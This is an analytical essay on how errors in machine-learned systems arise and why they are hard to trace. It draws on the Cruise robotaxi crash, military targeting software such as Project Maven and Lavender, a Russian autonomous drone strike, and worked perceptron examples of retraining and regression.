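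Although these rates support Cummings's view that something is wrong, Goodall doubts that sudden braking is the cause. Other vehicles hit stopped self-driving cars more often than moving ones, so Goodall considers where and when the cars stop at intersections a more plausible factor than unusually hard braking. For example, a car might wait at an intersection when the driver behind expects it to go.

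Goodall's evidence does not rule out false detections. It records whether the car had stopped at the moment of impact, so a car that braked to a halt for a phantom obstacle and was then hit also counts as stopped. The data also end in March 2020, and the cars of 2023 ran different software.

The record of Uber's test fleet also counts against the inference. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash in March 2018, the fleet had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, according to the NTSB. In 25 of these, another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. If Uber's software suppressed emergency braking throughout that period, phantom braking is a less likely explanation for most of the rear-end crashes.

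A collision from behind is therefore weak evidence of a false detection. To establish that a detection was false, investigators would need the car's log to find which detected object triggered the braking, and video to confirm that it wasn't there. Cummings's 50 per cent is better read as an upper limit for this type of crash than as a count of detector errors.

### The Cruise crash

Cummings's best example of an unexpected action by others is a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 6 metres.

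Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of its review in a filing to a California regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines in the published material into one. Counted from the moment when the taxi hit the woman, the main events were these:

1. At 7.9 seconds before the impact, she entered the crosswalk. The taxi was accelerating away from a traffic light and had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. A deep-learning model predicted that she would leave its lane in time, so the taxi kept accelerating.
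2. At 4.8 seconds, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software considered only whether either of them would enter the taxi's own path, and did not respond.
3. At 2.9 seconds, the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. The taxi was travelling at about 18 mph, and within a second its tracking of her became intermittent.
4. At 0.78 seconds, she landed in the taxi's lane. The taxi was then 6.6 metres from the point where it would hit her.
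5. At 0.25 seconds, the software ordered braking and steering because it had detected an occupied space, which it could no longer track accurately as a person. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph.
6. At 1.78 seconds after the impact, the taxi came to a stop. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, with the woman underneath, and reached 7.7 mph.
7. At 5.8 seconds, the software registered a problem with the wheel speeds, caused by her body resisting the movement. The taxi stopped for good at 8.8 seconds.

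The taxi drove on because of a rule about what to do after a collision, which depended partly on where the software located the impact. After a frontal impact with a person, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but after a side impact it pulled over to the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the system relied on could detect little more than the woman's raised leg. The recorded track did not match her real position, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the taxi.

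The taxi was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it had no need to move. But its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the place as a valid stop. According to Cruise's published account, either a correct impact location or a correct map label would probably have kept the taxi still. The uncertainty about whether the object was a person made no difference at this stage, because after a collision the software treated anything other than a vehicle or another large object as a person.

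Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman calls such cases functional insufficiencies, in which a system works as built but is not capable enough for the situation. He suggests that the pull-over rule may have been a reaction to intense criticism of driverless taxis that had stopped and blocked traffic. Remote operators connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited for them before moving.

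### Disagreements about the Cruise crash

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact either, but would not have driven on without checking what had happened. The woman landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, and the taxi would have had to start braking by then to avoid touching her.

Koopman is more critical of the taxi's behaviour before that moment. The woman was in its lane for 2.6 seconds, during which the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other steps to protect them. Koopman also regards the Nissan's collision as a warning the taxi should have responded to. He cautions that both the technical review and the accompanying legal report probably present Cruise as favourably as possible, since the company wanted to regain regulators'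 trust.

Cummings agrees with Koopman that the taxi should have driven more defensively, but one of her claims conflicts with the published timeline. She writes that the taxi "predicted this collision at least seven seconds before the pedestrian was hit" and sped up anyway. The timeline contains no such prediction. Its first recorded prediction of an imminent collision came 0.41 seconds before the impact. Cummings may be referring to the software's prediction, 7.7 seconds before the impact, that the woman would cross the taxi's lane and be gone before the taxi arrived. The taxi did speed up, but it did so because its software predicted that the road would be clear.

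Cummings also says that the taxi "forgot" the woman because computer vision has no memory. The word, which Koopman also uses, fairly describes how the taxi behaved, but a lack of memory does not explain it. The software had tracked her for more than half a minute before it began to lose track of her, and after the impact it used its most recent tracking data, which were wrong, to determine where she was. Uber's remedy after Tempe, keeping an object's earlier positions when its class changes, would not have corrected those data.

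## What is known about such errors in weapons?

No public account of a learned component in a weapon is as detailed as the NTSB's reconstruction of the Tempe crash. Journalists have obtained error rates for military recognition software but can rarely connect those rates to a particular strike. They have also documented strikes that killed civilians, but often could not establish whether a model's output was wrong or whether anyone used a model at all. The evidence of learned errors is strongest for the American programme Project Maven and the Israeli system Lavender, and weaker for a Russian drone that killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Preliminary findings on the US strike on an Iranian school earlier that year point to a cause other than a learned error.

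### Project Maven

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone video with machine learning. The programme's first models learned to detect objects such as people and vehicles. The software company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines such detections with other data. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes it as a decision-support system. It helps soldiers find possible targets in satellite and other images, then passes strike requests up the chain of command. People still decide whether an object is a lawful target and whether to fire at it.

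Published accuracy figures for Maven differ widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives about 80 per cent accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building a week after combat trials began. The journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, for which she interviewed hundreds of people, gives much lower figures. More than half of the early detections were wrong, according to a review of the book by Kraus (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites the book as saying that the first generation of models were less than 30 per cent accurate, and at times less than 10, in new terrain and uncertain conditions.

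These figures may be compatible, because they come without a definition of accuracy. Suppose a drone films 100 vehicles, and a model detects 80 of them but also reports 100 vehicles that do not exist. It has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 100 of its 180 detections, or 56 per cent, are wrong. Both "80 per cent accurate" and "wrong more than half the time" would describe this model.

Conditions probably explain part of the difference too. Snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, which records civilian harm in war. Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in deserts such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. Soldiers told Probasco's team that an algorithm had got worse when the weather changed, and that they worked with its developers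 to improve it. The same kind of distribution shift probably caused the poor results in the Air Force experiment.

Wrong detections were therefore common, at least in the early years, but nobody has publicly traced a death to one. The special operations troops who first received Maven in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. As the software improved, people came to rely on it more. One officer told Manson that he approved its conclusions in quick succession.

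Army leaders hope that units using such software will eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. Probasco describes a targeting cell of roughly 20 people. If each decision took only one person, that person would have about 72 seconds to make it. That may be enough time to reject a rock that the model has marked as a vehicle, but not to find out who is inside an actual vehicle. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

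### Lavender

Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed it in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had learned the characteristics of known operatives, such as their communication patterns, and scored other people in Gaza by how closely they matched those characteristics. At one stage, it had identified 37,000 potential targets.

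About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to use the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence for each person. One source, whom Airwars also quotes, spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt he was only "a stamp of approval".

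The remaining 10 per cent is the reported error rate, measured as a share of the people Lavender marked. It therefore already reflects how rare militants are in the population, unlike the false alarm rate in the earlier calculation about searching for suspects. If it applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them had no affiliation with Hamas. The number of these people the army attacked is unknown.

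The true error rate could be higher than the measured one, which depends on how the checkers defined an affiliation. One of Abraham's sources said that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data. Those workers would have been wrongly labelled, and a model trained on such labels would tend to mark other civil defence workers too. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted these results as correct.

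The Israeli army disputed the account, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must verify independently that each target meets the legal requirements. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and outsiders have neither the sample nor the model. If the officers are right, Lavender is the clearest known case of learned errors that put people on a list of targets. But people still made important decisions, including what score made someone a target and how briefly to check the result.

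### The Zaporizhzhia drone

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The *New York Times* reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone that killed them. Experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

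Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence, which comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was a Molniya, flying in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for an operator to control them. Inside, investigators found a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could view the stored terrain images it used for navigation. They also examined its code and said it showed what kinds of targets the drone had been trained to recognise.

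The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody steered the drone in its final seconds. Ukrainian analysts had found the same combination in another Russian model, the V2U, which lacks the parts an operator would need to control it but has enough computing power to run recognition software. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* adds that these drones have been seen selecting targets independently. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said in an interview that such drones do not need a specific target. According to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), an operator can give one a direction and a type of object to look for, such as a warehouse.

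In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the gas station, and the software was meant to select what to hit there. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. But The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the gas station and exploded beside it. This behaviour was unintended, but it could have had several causes. The recognition model may have missed the tanks or mistaken something else for them. It may have recognised them correctly, but the guidance software then set a path through the building. Or the drone may have been unable to turn in time.

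A record of what the model detected in the last few seconds would help distinguish these possibilities, but the published accounts mention none. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Ukraine also has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, though its officials let the reporters inspect the hardware.

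The deaths do not prove a learned error, because the operators sent an explosive drone to a gas station in a city, where people could have died even if it had hit the propane tanks as planned. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea, where no deaths from them have been reported.

### Barisha and the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

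In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm worker called Barakat home. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected the vehicle, which the military's human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

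As far as is publicly known, Maven's output was correct, since the model had learned to find vehicles and it detected one. A person decided that the vehicle was a threat. But the helicopters might never have attacked it without the detection, so a correct output may have contributed to two deaths. That assessment would change if the software had also labelled the vehicle as hostile, but its exact output is not public. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

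In another case, it is uncertain whether a model was even used. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that month that Maven's computer vision had helped to identify them. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian.

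When Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Even if it was, the car may have been the intended target. The mistake would then have been failing to notice the person beside it or deciding to attack anyway, and not necessarily a wrong detection.

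### Strikes in Somalia

Comparing many strikes could reveal an effect that single cases cannot. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars' records to compare alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Airwars compiles these records from military statements, news reports, photographs, social media and internal documents obtained by journalists (The Intercept, 2020). The table uses the figures in Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis.

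| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which explains 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 come from the higher number of deaths per strike. The share of strikes with casualties also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to roughly 31 of 153, but this could be chance. By a rough calculation, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

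Other changes happened around the time Maven arrived. Shortly beforehand, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules requiring US forces to have near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Each change could increase both the number of strikes and the risk to civilians. In one strike under the looser rules, a US task force mistook a woman and a child for a man, according to The Intercept (2023).

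The date Maven arrived is also a poor guide to when it was used, because the troops in Somalia initially disconnected the software. Counting every strike after December 2017 as an AI strike would therefore probably include some that took place while nobody was using it.

Deaths per strike would not isolate Maven's effect either. Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so it may have caused some of the additional strikes. To separate its effect from other factors, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not but followed the same rules of engagement. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven. Shabibi acknowledges this difficulty, and the figures are consistent with his narrower conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. They do not establish that it increased harm, although the headline suggests that it did.

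### The school in Minab

On the first day of the US war with Iran in 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at at least 168, including over 100 children under 12, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

A preliminary US military investigation found that the strike probably resulted from outdated intelligence, according to an NPR account reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*. NPR also reported that nobody had confirmed a role for AI and that the Pentagon was still examining whether Maven had played any part.

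Outdated intelligence is a plausible explanation. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building was inside the Guards' compound until a wall separated them, sometime between 2013 and 2016. A target record from before then would have described the building as part of a military site. If analysts or software relied on such a record, the mistake was in the information they received, and Maven displaying the target would not make it a learned error.

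### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Systems that follow written rules can also misidentify targets. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing both crew members of a British Tornado on 23 March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April.

In the first case, the British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. Engineers had written the criteria for this class to cover such missiles worldwide, not just those that Iraq might have, and they were so broad that the descending Tornado met them. The system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly gave no response, probably because of a fault. The crew, who had been trained mainly to recognise threats rather than to spot false alarms, fired.

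The Patriot's output was as wrong as a learned classifier's mistake would be, and the crew trusted it in much the same way. However, the board could read the criteria, compare them with the Tornado's flight and identify which were too broad. Investigators outside the military do not even have the output from the suspected cases involving learned components, and the weights that produced it contain no such list of criteria.

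### Can recognition software reduce civilian harm?

People also misread surveillance video. In November 2015, US forces in Ramadi, Iraq, killed a child they had mistaken for "an unknown heavy object" that someone was dragging. According to Airwars, reviewers recognised the child only when they watched the footage on a 62-inch television. A well-trained model that examined every frame at full resolution might therefore have detected the child in time.

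Maven's supporters make a similar argument about the 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, in which the US military did not use Maven. A member of the project's team wrote that the victims would have survived if resistance from Google employees had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. The Kabul case is less convincing than the one in Ramadi. Investigators noted that trees and a courtyard overhang had limited the drone's view, and a model cannot detect people hidden from the camera.

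There is some direct evidence that software can notice people whom human observers miss. During one US raid, an early Maven algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom no human observer had seen. Software might also be used to look for contradictions in the evidence. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes authorising fire on the wrong location as a US Army officer in Afghanistan in 2009, wounding two of his own soldiers. Intercepted radio messages, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He believes AI that combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting it make the decision.

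Whether such software protects civilians depends on what its developers train it to find. A model that marks vehicles gives a commander more possible targets, as it did in Barisha. One that marks children, schools or people close to a target could give the commander reasons not to fire. In Minab, software that compared the target record with recent satellite images might have detected the wall around the school. Finding targets and finding signs of civilians require different labels, and a high score on the first task is weak evidence that a model can do the second.

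Better detection can also make more strikes possible, so recognition software could make each strike safer and still increase the number of civilians killed. When strikes in Somalia rose from 64 to 153, civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep the total from rising. Kraus concludes that the net effect of automation on civilian deaths is unclear, partly because faster targeting could lead commanders to attack in riskier places.

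### Secrecy

Secrecy makes the benefits of military AI as hard to verify as its errors. Project Maven's budget is classified, and the Pentagon has exempted the project from freedom-of-information requests since shortly after Google employees protested in 2018 against the company's involvement. Manson's interviews are the main public source on Maven's early performance, but Kraus notes that people in the project may sometimes have given her a selective view. Probasco's study of how the military and its contractors built the Maven Smart System left out operational details because US forces were still using the system.

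Official casualty figures are also incomplete. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary of its records, estimates that US actions there since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. Airwars counts only incidents that US forces have confirmed or for which it considers the local reporting fair, so its estimate is lower than the 244 to 407 deaths that local sources allege. US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, although it had announced at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia in 2026 by the beginning of December, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Anyone repeating Shabibi's comparison for recent years would therefore have even less official information to use.

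A drone that hits its target usually destroys its own computer, along with evidence that could explain why it chose that target. *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) cites Beskrestnov's report that an AI-equipped Molniya also carried a separate circuit that would blow it up if someone opened the cover. Investigators can therefore mostly examine only drones that failed to explode, which may not behave like the ones that did.

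Militaries may never have recorded the role of the software, so releasing more documents would not answer every question. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not investigate the technology used to choose targets. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, has introduced a standard notice for intelligence products generated by AI. If the military kept that notice in the file for each strike, investigators could at least tell which strikes relied on such products. To find a learned error, they would also need the original images, the version of the model and its output at the time.

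## Why can the error not be traced to a line of code?

An error in a learned component often has no faulty line of code behind it. The programs that train and run the model both work correctly, and the mistake is in the weights, which training calculated from all the examples together. Some errors in learned components do come from ordinary bugs, and errors in ordinary software can also be hard to trace.

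### How engineers find an ordinary bug

Suppose a car brakes too late for a stopped lorry, and engineers wrote its braking rule by hand. The rule requires the car to brake when the lorry is *v*²/2*a* away, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the deceleration. At 20 m/s and 8 m/s², this is 25 metres. The engineers look for the bug in three steps:

1. They reproduce the failure by running the program again with the recorded speed and distance.
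2. They step through the program with a debugger, a tool that pauses after each instruction and displays the current values.
3. They compare these values with the requirement. One line gives a stopping distance of 2.5 metres, because it doubles the speed instead of squaring it.

Correcting that line fixes the error at every speed. The engineers can also look up which other parts of the program use the line's result, so they know what else the correction will change.

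Engineers can reproduce a learned component's failure if the car recorded exactly what its sensors delivered. Driving towards a similar lorry may not be enough, because every pixel will be slightly different. When engineers step through the program, they see millions or billions of correct multiplications and additions. No requirement states what these intermediate results should be, so the engineers have nothing to compare them with.

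### A perceptron worked by hand

The perceptron, a simple learning program from the 1950s, is small enough to train on paper. Imagine a toy car that takes two measurements of an object, the strength of its radar echo *r* and its brightness in the camera image *b*. The car calculates a score and brakes if the score is above zero:

score = *w*₁*r* + *w*₂*b*

Both weights start at zero, and the training program goes through the examples in turn. If the score has the right sign, the weights stay the same. If the score has the wrong sign or is zero, the program adds the object's measurements to the weights when the car should brake and subtracts them when it should not.

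| Example | *r*, *b* | Should the car brake? | Score | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | 2, 1 | Yes | 0 | 2, 1 |
| Wet patch | 1, 3 | No | 5 | 1, −2 |
| Cyclist | 3, 2 | Yes | −1 | 4, 0 |
| Plastic bag | 1, 2 | No | 4 | 3, −2 |

In the second round, the scores are 4, −3, 5 and −1. All have the right sign, so training ends. The final weights are a running sum of the examples that the model got wrong:

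(2, 1) − (1, 3) + (3, 2) − (1, 2) = (3, −2)

The toy car then approaches a metal drain cover in low sun, with *r* = 5 and *b* = 7. The score is 3 × 5 − 2 × 7, or 1, so the car brakes for no reason. Since the weights are a sum of examples, the score is also a sum, with one contribution from each example:

17 − 26 + 29 − 19 = 1

Leaving any one of the four examples out of training corrects the mistake, and the car ignores the drain cover. Without the cyclist, the weights are 4 and −3 and the score is −1. Leaving out the parked car gives weights of 3 and −3, as does leaving out the plastic bag, and leaving out the wet patch gives 1 and −1. The cyclist contributes the most towards braking, with 29, but the mistake also depended on the other three examples, including the wet patch and the plastic bag, which taught the car when not to brake. All four examples have correct labels, and every line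 of the training program does what it should.

### From four examples to a deep network

Similarly, *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) shows that a deep network's output is approximately a sum of contributions from its training examples. Each contribution depends on how similar the example is to the new input, by a measure that accounts for how the weights changed during training. The paper therefore describes the weights as a superposition of the training examples.

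The numbers are much larger than in the toy car. ResNet-50, the image network from the seed experiments, has about 25 million weights. A common training recipe goes through 1.28 million images 90 times in batches of 256 and adjusts the weights after each batch, for a total of 450,000 adjustments. Most adjustments change nearly all the weights slightly, so a photograph of a pedestrian also affects weights that the network uses to recognise lorries.

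The toy car's weights are readable, since −2 means that brightness counts against braking. In a deep network, training spreads each feature over many weights, and each weight helps to recognise many kinds of object, so none of the 25 million numbers in the file stands for "pedestrian" on its own.

### Correct code and missing specifications

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) points out that a network can behave wrongly even when the code that builds it has no bugs, for example because its training set was unbalanced. Salay and colleagues say a trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, within the limits of the model and the learning method. They therefore do not accept training as a check that the model does what its designers want.

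Engineers can call a line of code wrong only if they have a statement of what it should do. According to Salay and colleagues, ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that engineers fully specify a component's behaviour and then check each stage of development against that specification. A training set cannot replace a full specification because it never covers every case.

For some tasks, nobody may be able to write a full specification. Delseny and colleagues illustrate this with the word "pedestrian". A dictionary defines it as "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. Engineers could write "person" instead, but the dictionary defines that as "human", which is no easier to find in an image. Any definition in everyday language has this weakness, but it matters more for machine learning because the words are so far removed from the data, here a grid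 of pixel values.

Delseny and colleagues conclude that the data set must count as part of the specification. But if no example in it shows a person pushing a bicycle, a model can fail to recognise such a person without contradicting the data set.

Engineers can still specify some requirements, such as "identify pedestrians", which is clear enough to link to the danger of hitting one. Salay and colleagues also suggest partial rules, such as rejecting any supposed pedestrian taller than 9 feet (2.7 metres). Engineers can use these requirements and rules to tell that an output is wrong, but not to tell which of the calculations behind it should have come out differently.

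### Entangled changes

In ordinary software, engineers can usually predict which parts of a program a change will affect, because tools list the dependencies between them. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, from their experience at Google, that this is much harder with machine learning, a problem they summarised as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the typical values of one input change, retraining may alter the weights of all the others. Adding or removing an input, selecting the data differently or changing a training setting can have the same effect.

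Even correcting an input can cause errors, because a model trained on a badly calibrated signal has adapted to it. Suppose the toy car's radar has always read one unit too low, and the supplier fixes this with an update. The plastic bag now measures 2 and 2, so its score in the unchanged model rises from −1 to 2, and the car wrongly brakes for it.

Sculley and colleagues describe a similar problem in systems that combine several models. Such systems often work well because the models make different mistakes. Improving one model can make the combined result worse if that model's remaining mistakes coincide more often with those of the others.

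Most outputs usually stay the same after a small change, so the phrase "Changing Anything Changes Everything" exaggerates. But engineers cannot tell in advance which outputs will stay the same, so they have to retest all of them. End-to-end driving models are the most exposed to this problem because they have no fixed boundaries between parts. Salay and colleagues note that engineers may find distinct functions inside such a network, but retraining on slightly different data can rearrange those functions arbitrarily.

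### Training randomness

Engineers might repeat the training to find out where a mistake came from, but the mistake may not appear the second time. If the toy car learns from the same four examples in a different order (cyclist, plastic bag, parked car, wet patch), its final weights are 3 and −3. It still classifies all four correctly, but it no longer brakes for the drain cover.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, measured where such differences come from in deep networks. They trained five copies of a small image network on CIFAR-10 under each of several conditions. The table shows the average share of test images on which two copies gave different answers.

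| Kept the same in every copy | Trained on CPUs | Trained on GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Order of the examples | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Both | 0% | 3.7% |

When the starting weights and the order of the examples were both fixed, the copies trained on CPUs (ordinary computer processors) had identical weights. On GPUs, the graphics chips that developers normally use for training, the weights differed within 100 steps. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary. Because the GPU rounds each result, a different order can change the last digit of the sum. Developers can often force a fixed order, but this usually slows training.

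Such tiny differences can grow during training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks on the same data in the same order, but slightly altered one network of each pair at a chosen moment. Early in training, altering a single weight was enough to make the two networks reach different solutions. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same result for an early change of only 10⁻⁷.

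This sensitivity fades quickly as training continues, and Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random starting weights. Many driving models start from pretrained networks, so retraining them may be more repeatable than these experiments suggest.

Mistakes vary between copies much more than correct answers do. On ImageNet, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that copies disagreed on 6 per cent of the images a model classified correctly, but on 45 per cent of those it got wrong. So if engineers change something, retrain the model and find that a mistake has disappeared, they cannot conclude that what they changed was its cause.

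### Regressions after retraining

The toy car's developer could add the drain cover to the training set with the label "do not brake" and train the model again. The new weights are 5 and −5, and they classify all five examples correctly. But suppose the car then approaches a pedestrian in a reflective vest, with *r* = 3 and *b* = 4. The car would have braked with the old weights, which gave a score of 1, but it drives on with the new weights because the score is now −5.

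Weights of 11 and −8 would classify the pedestrian and all five examples correctly. The training program did not search for them because the weights 5 and −5 already worked for the five examples.

Software engineers call such a loss of earlier performance a regression. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured it by counting negative flips, which are examples that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. They compared two copies of the large image network ResNet-152 that differed only in their starting weights. Each was right on 78.3 per cent of ImageNet test images, but they differed on 10.4 per cent.

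If half of these differences are improvements, replacing one copy with the other introduces new errors on 5.2 per cent of the images. Even replacing AlexNet, a network from 2012, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 introduced new errors on about 3 per cent.

Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to agree with the old one, especially where the old one was right. In a test on a smaller network, this lowered the rate from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. Averaging the outputs of many networks lowered it to 1.7 per cent, but the combined model had about 16 times as many weights, so it would be hard to run in a car.

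Regressions also occur when developers only add data. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that the straightforward method, retraining the original pretrained model on the old and new data together, produces many negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) tries to keep negative flips below a set limit while teaching a model to decline questions it cannot answer.

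### Four meanings of tracing

People who disagree about whether an error is traceable may have different things in mind. They may want to trace it to a line of code, to weights, to training data or to a human decision. For the toy car's unnecessary braking, each has a different answer:

| Traced to | Answer for the drain cover |
|---|---|
| A line of code | No line is wrong |
| Weights | Changing either one is enough: 2 and −2 would be right, and so would 3 and −3 |
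| Training data | Leaving out any of the four examples corrects the mistake, and so does adding the drain cover |
| A human decision | Someone chose these two measurements and these four examples |

Researchers have tools that estimate which weights or training examples most influenced an output. But in a network with millions of weights, many different changes would correct the same mistake, so the tools cannot identify a single cause. An error can also result from an example that is missing from the training data, which a search of that data cannot find. When Major General Simpson blamed the training data for the errors of the Air Force's targeting program, he was describing a gap in the data rather than a faulty example.

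The human decisions behind a system are often easier to establish, such as which data to collect, what test score was good enough and where to use the system. These decisions can explain why a certain kind of error was likely, but rarely why the model made it in one frame and not in the next. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was easier to trace because it was a deliberate rule with a known reason, and its effect appeared in the car's records.

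### Replaying a frozen model

Engineers who have a model with frozen weights can run it again with the same input on the same hardware and software, reproduce its output, and inspect every intermediate value. Nobody can do this with a human driver's brain. But ResNet-50 performs about 4 billion multiplications for each image. A person who checked one per second would need more than 120 years and would find no mistakes in the arithmetic.

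Replaying the model is more useful for experiments in which engineers cover part of the image or change its brightness and see whether the error disappears. In 2016, after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* called it "hard (though not impossible)" to find the feature of an image that led to an error. Karl Iagnemma, who founded a driverless-taxi company, was more pessimistic about end-to-end systems, describing what they learn as "a fairly inscrutable function".

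If a car records its sensor data, engineers can often find out what the model reacted to, but they may still not know why training produced a model that reacts this way. Errors in weapons are harder to trace, at least for outsiders, who usually have neither the recording nor the model.

### Ordinary bugs in learned systems

Many failures that people attribute to learning may be ordinary bugs. For their taxonomy, Humbatova and colleagues first inspected a random sample of 100 bug reports and corrections from projects that use deep learning, and 97 concerned general programming rather than deep learning. Sculley and colleagues write that a mature system might contain at most 5 per cent machine-learning code. The rest mostly moves data in and out, and many ordinary mistakes can occur there, such as recording an input incorrectly for a few days.

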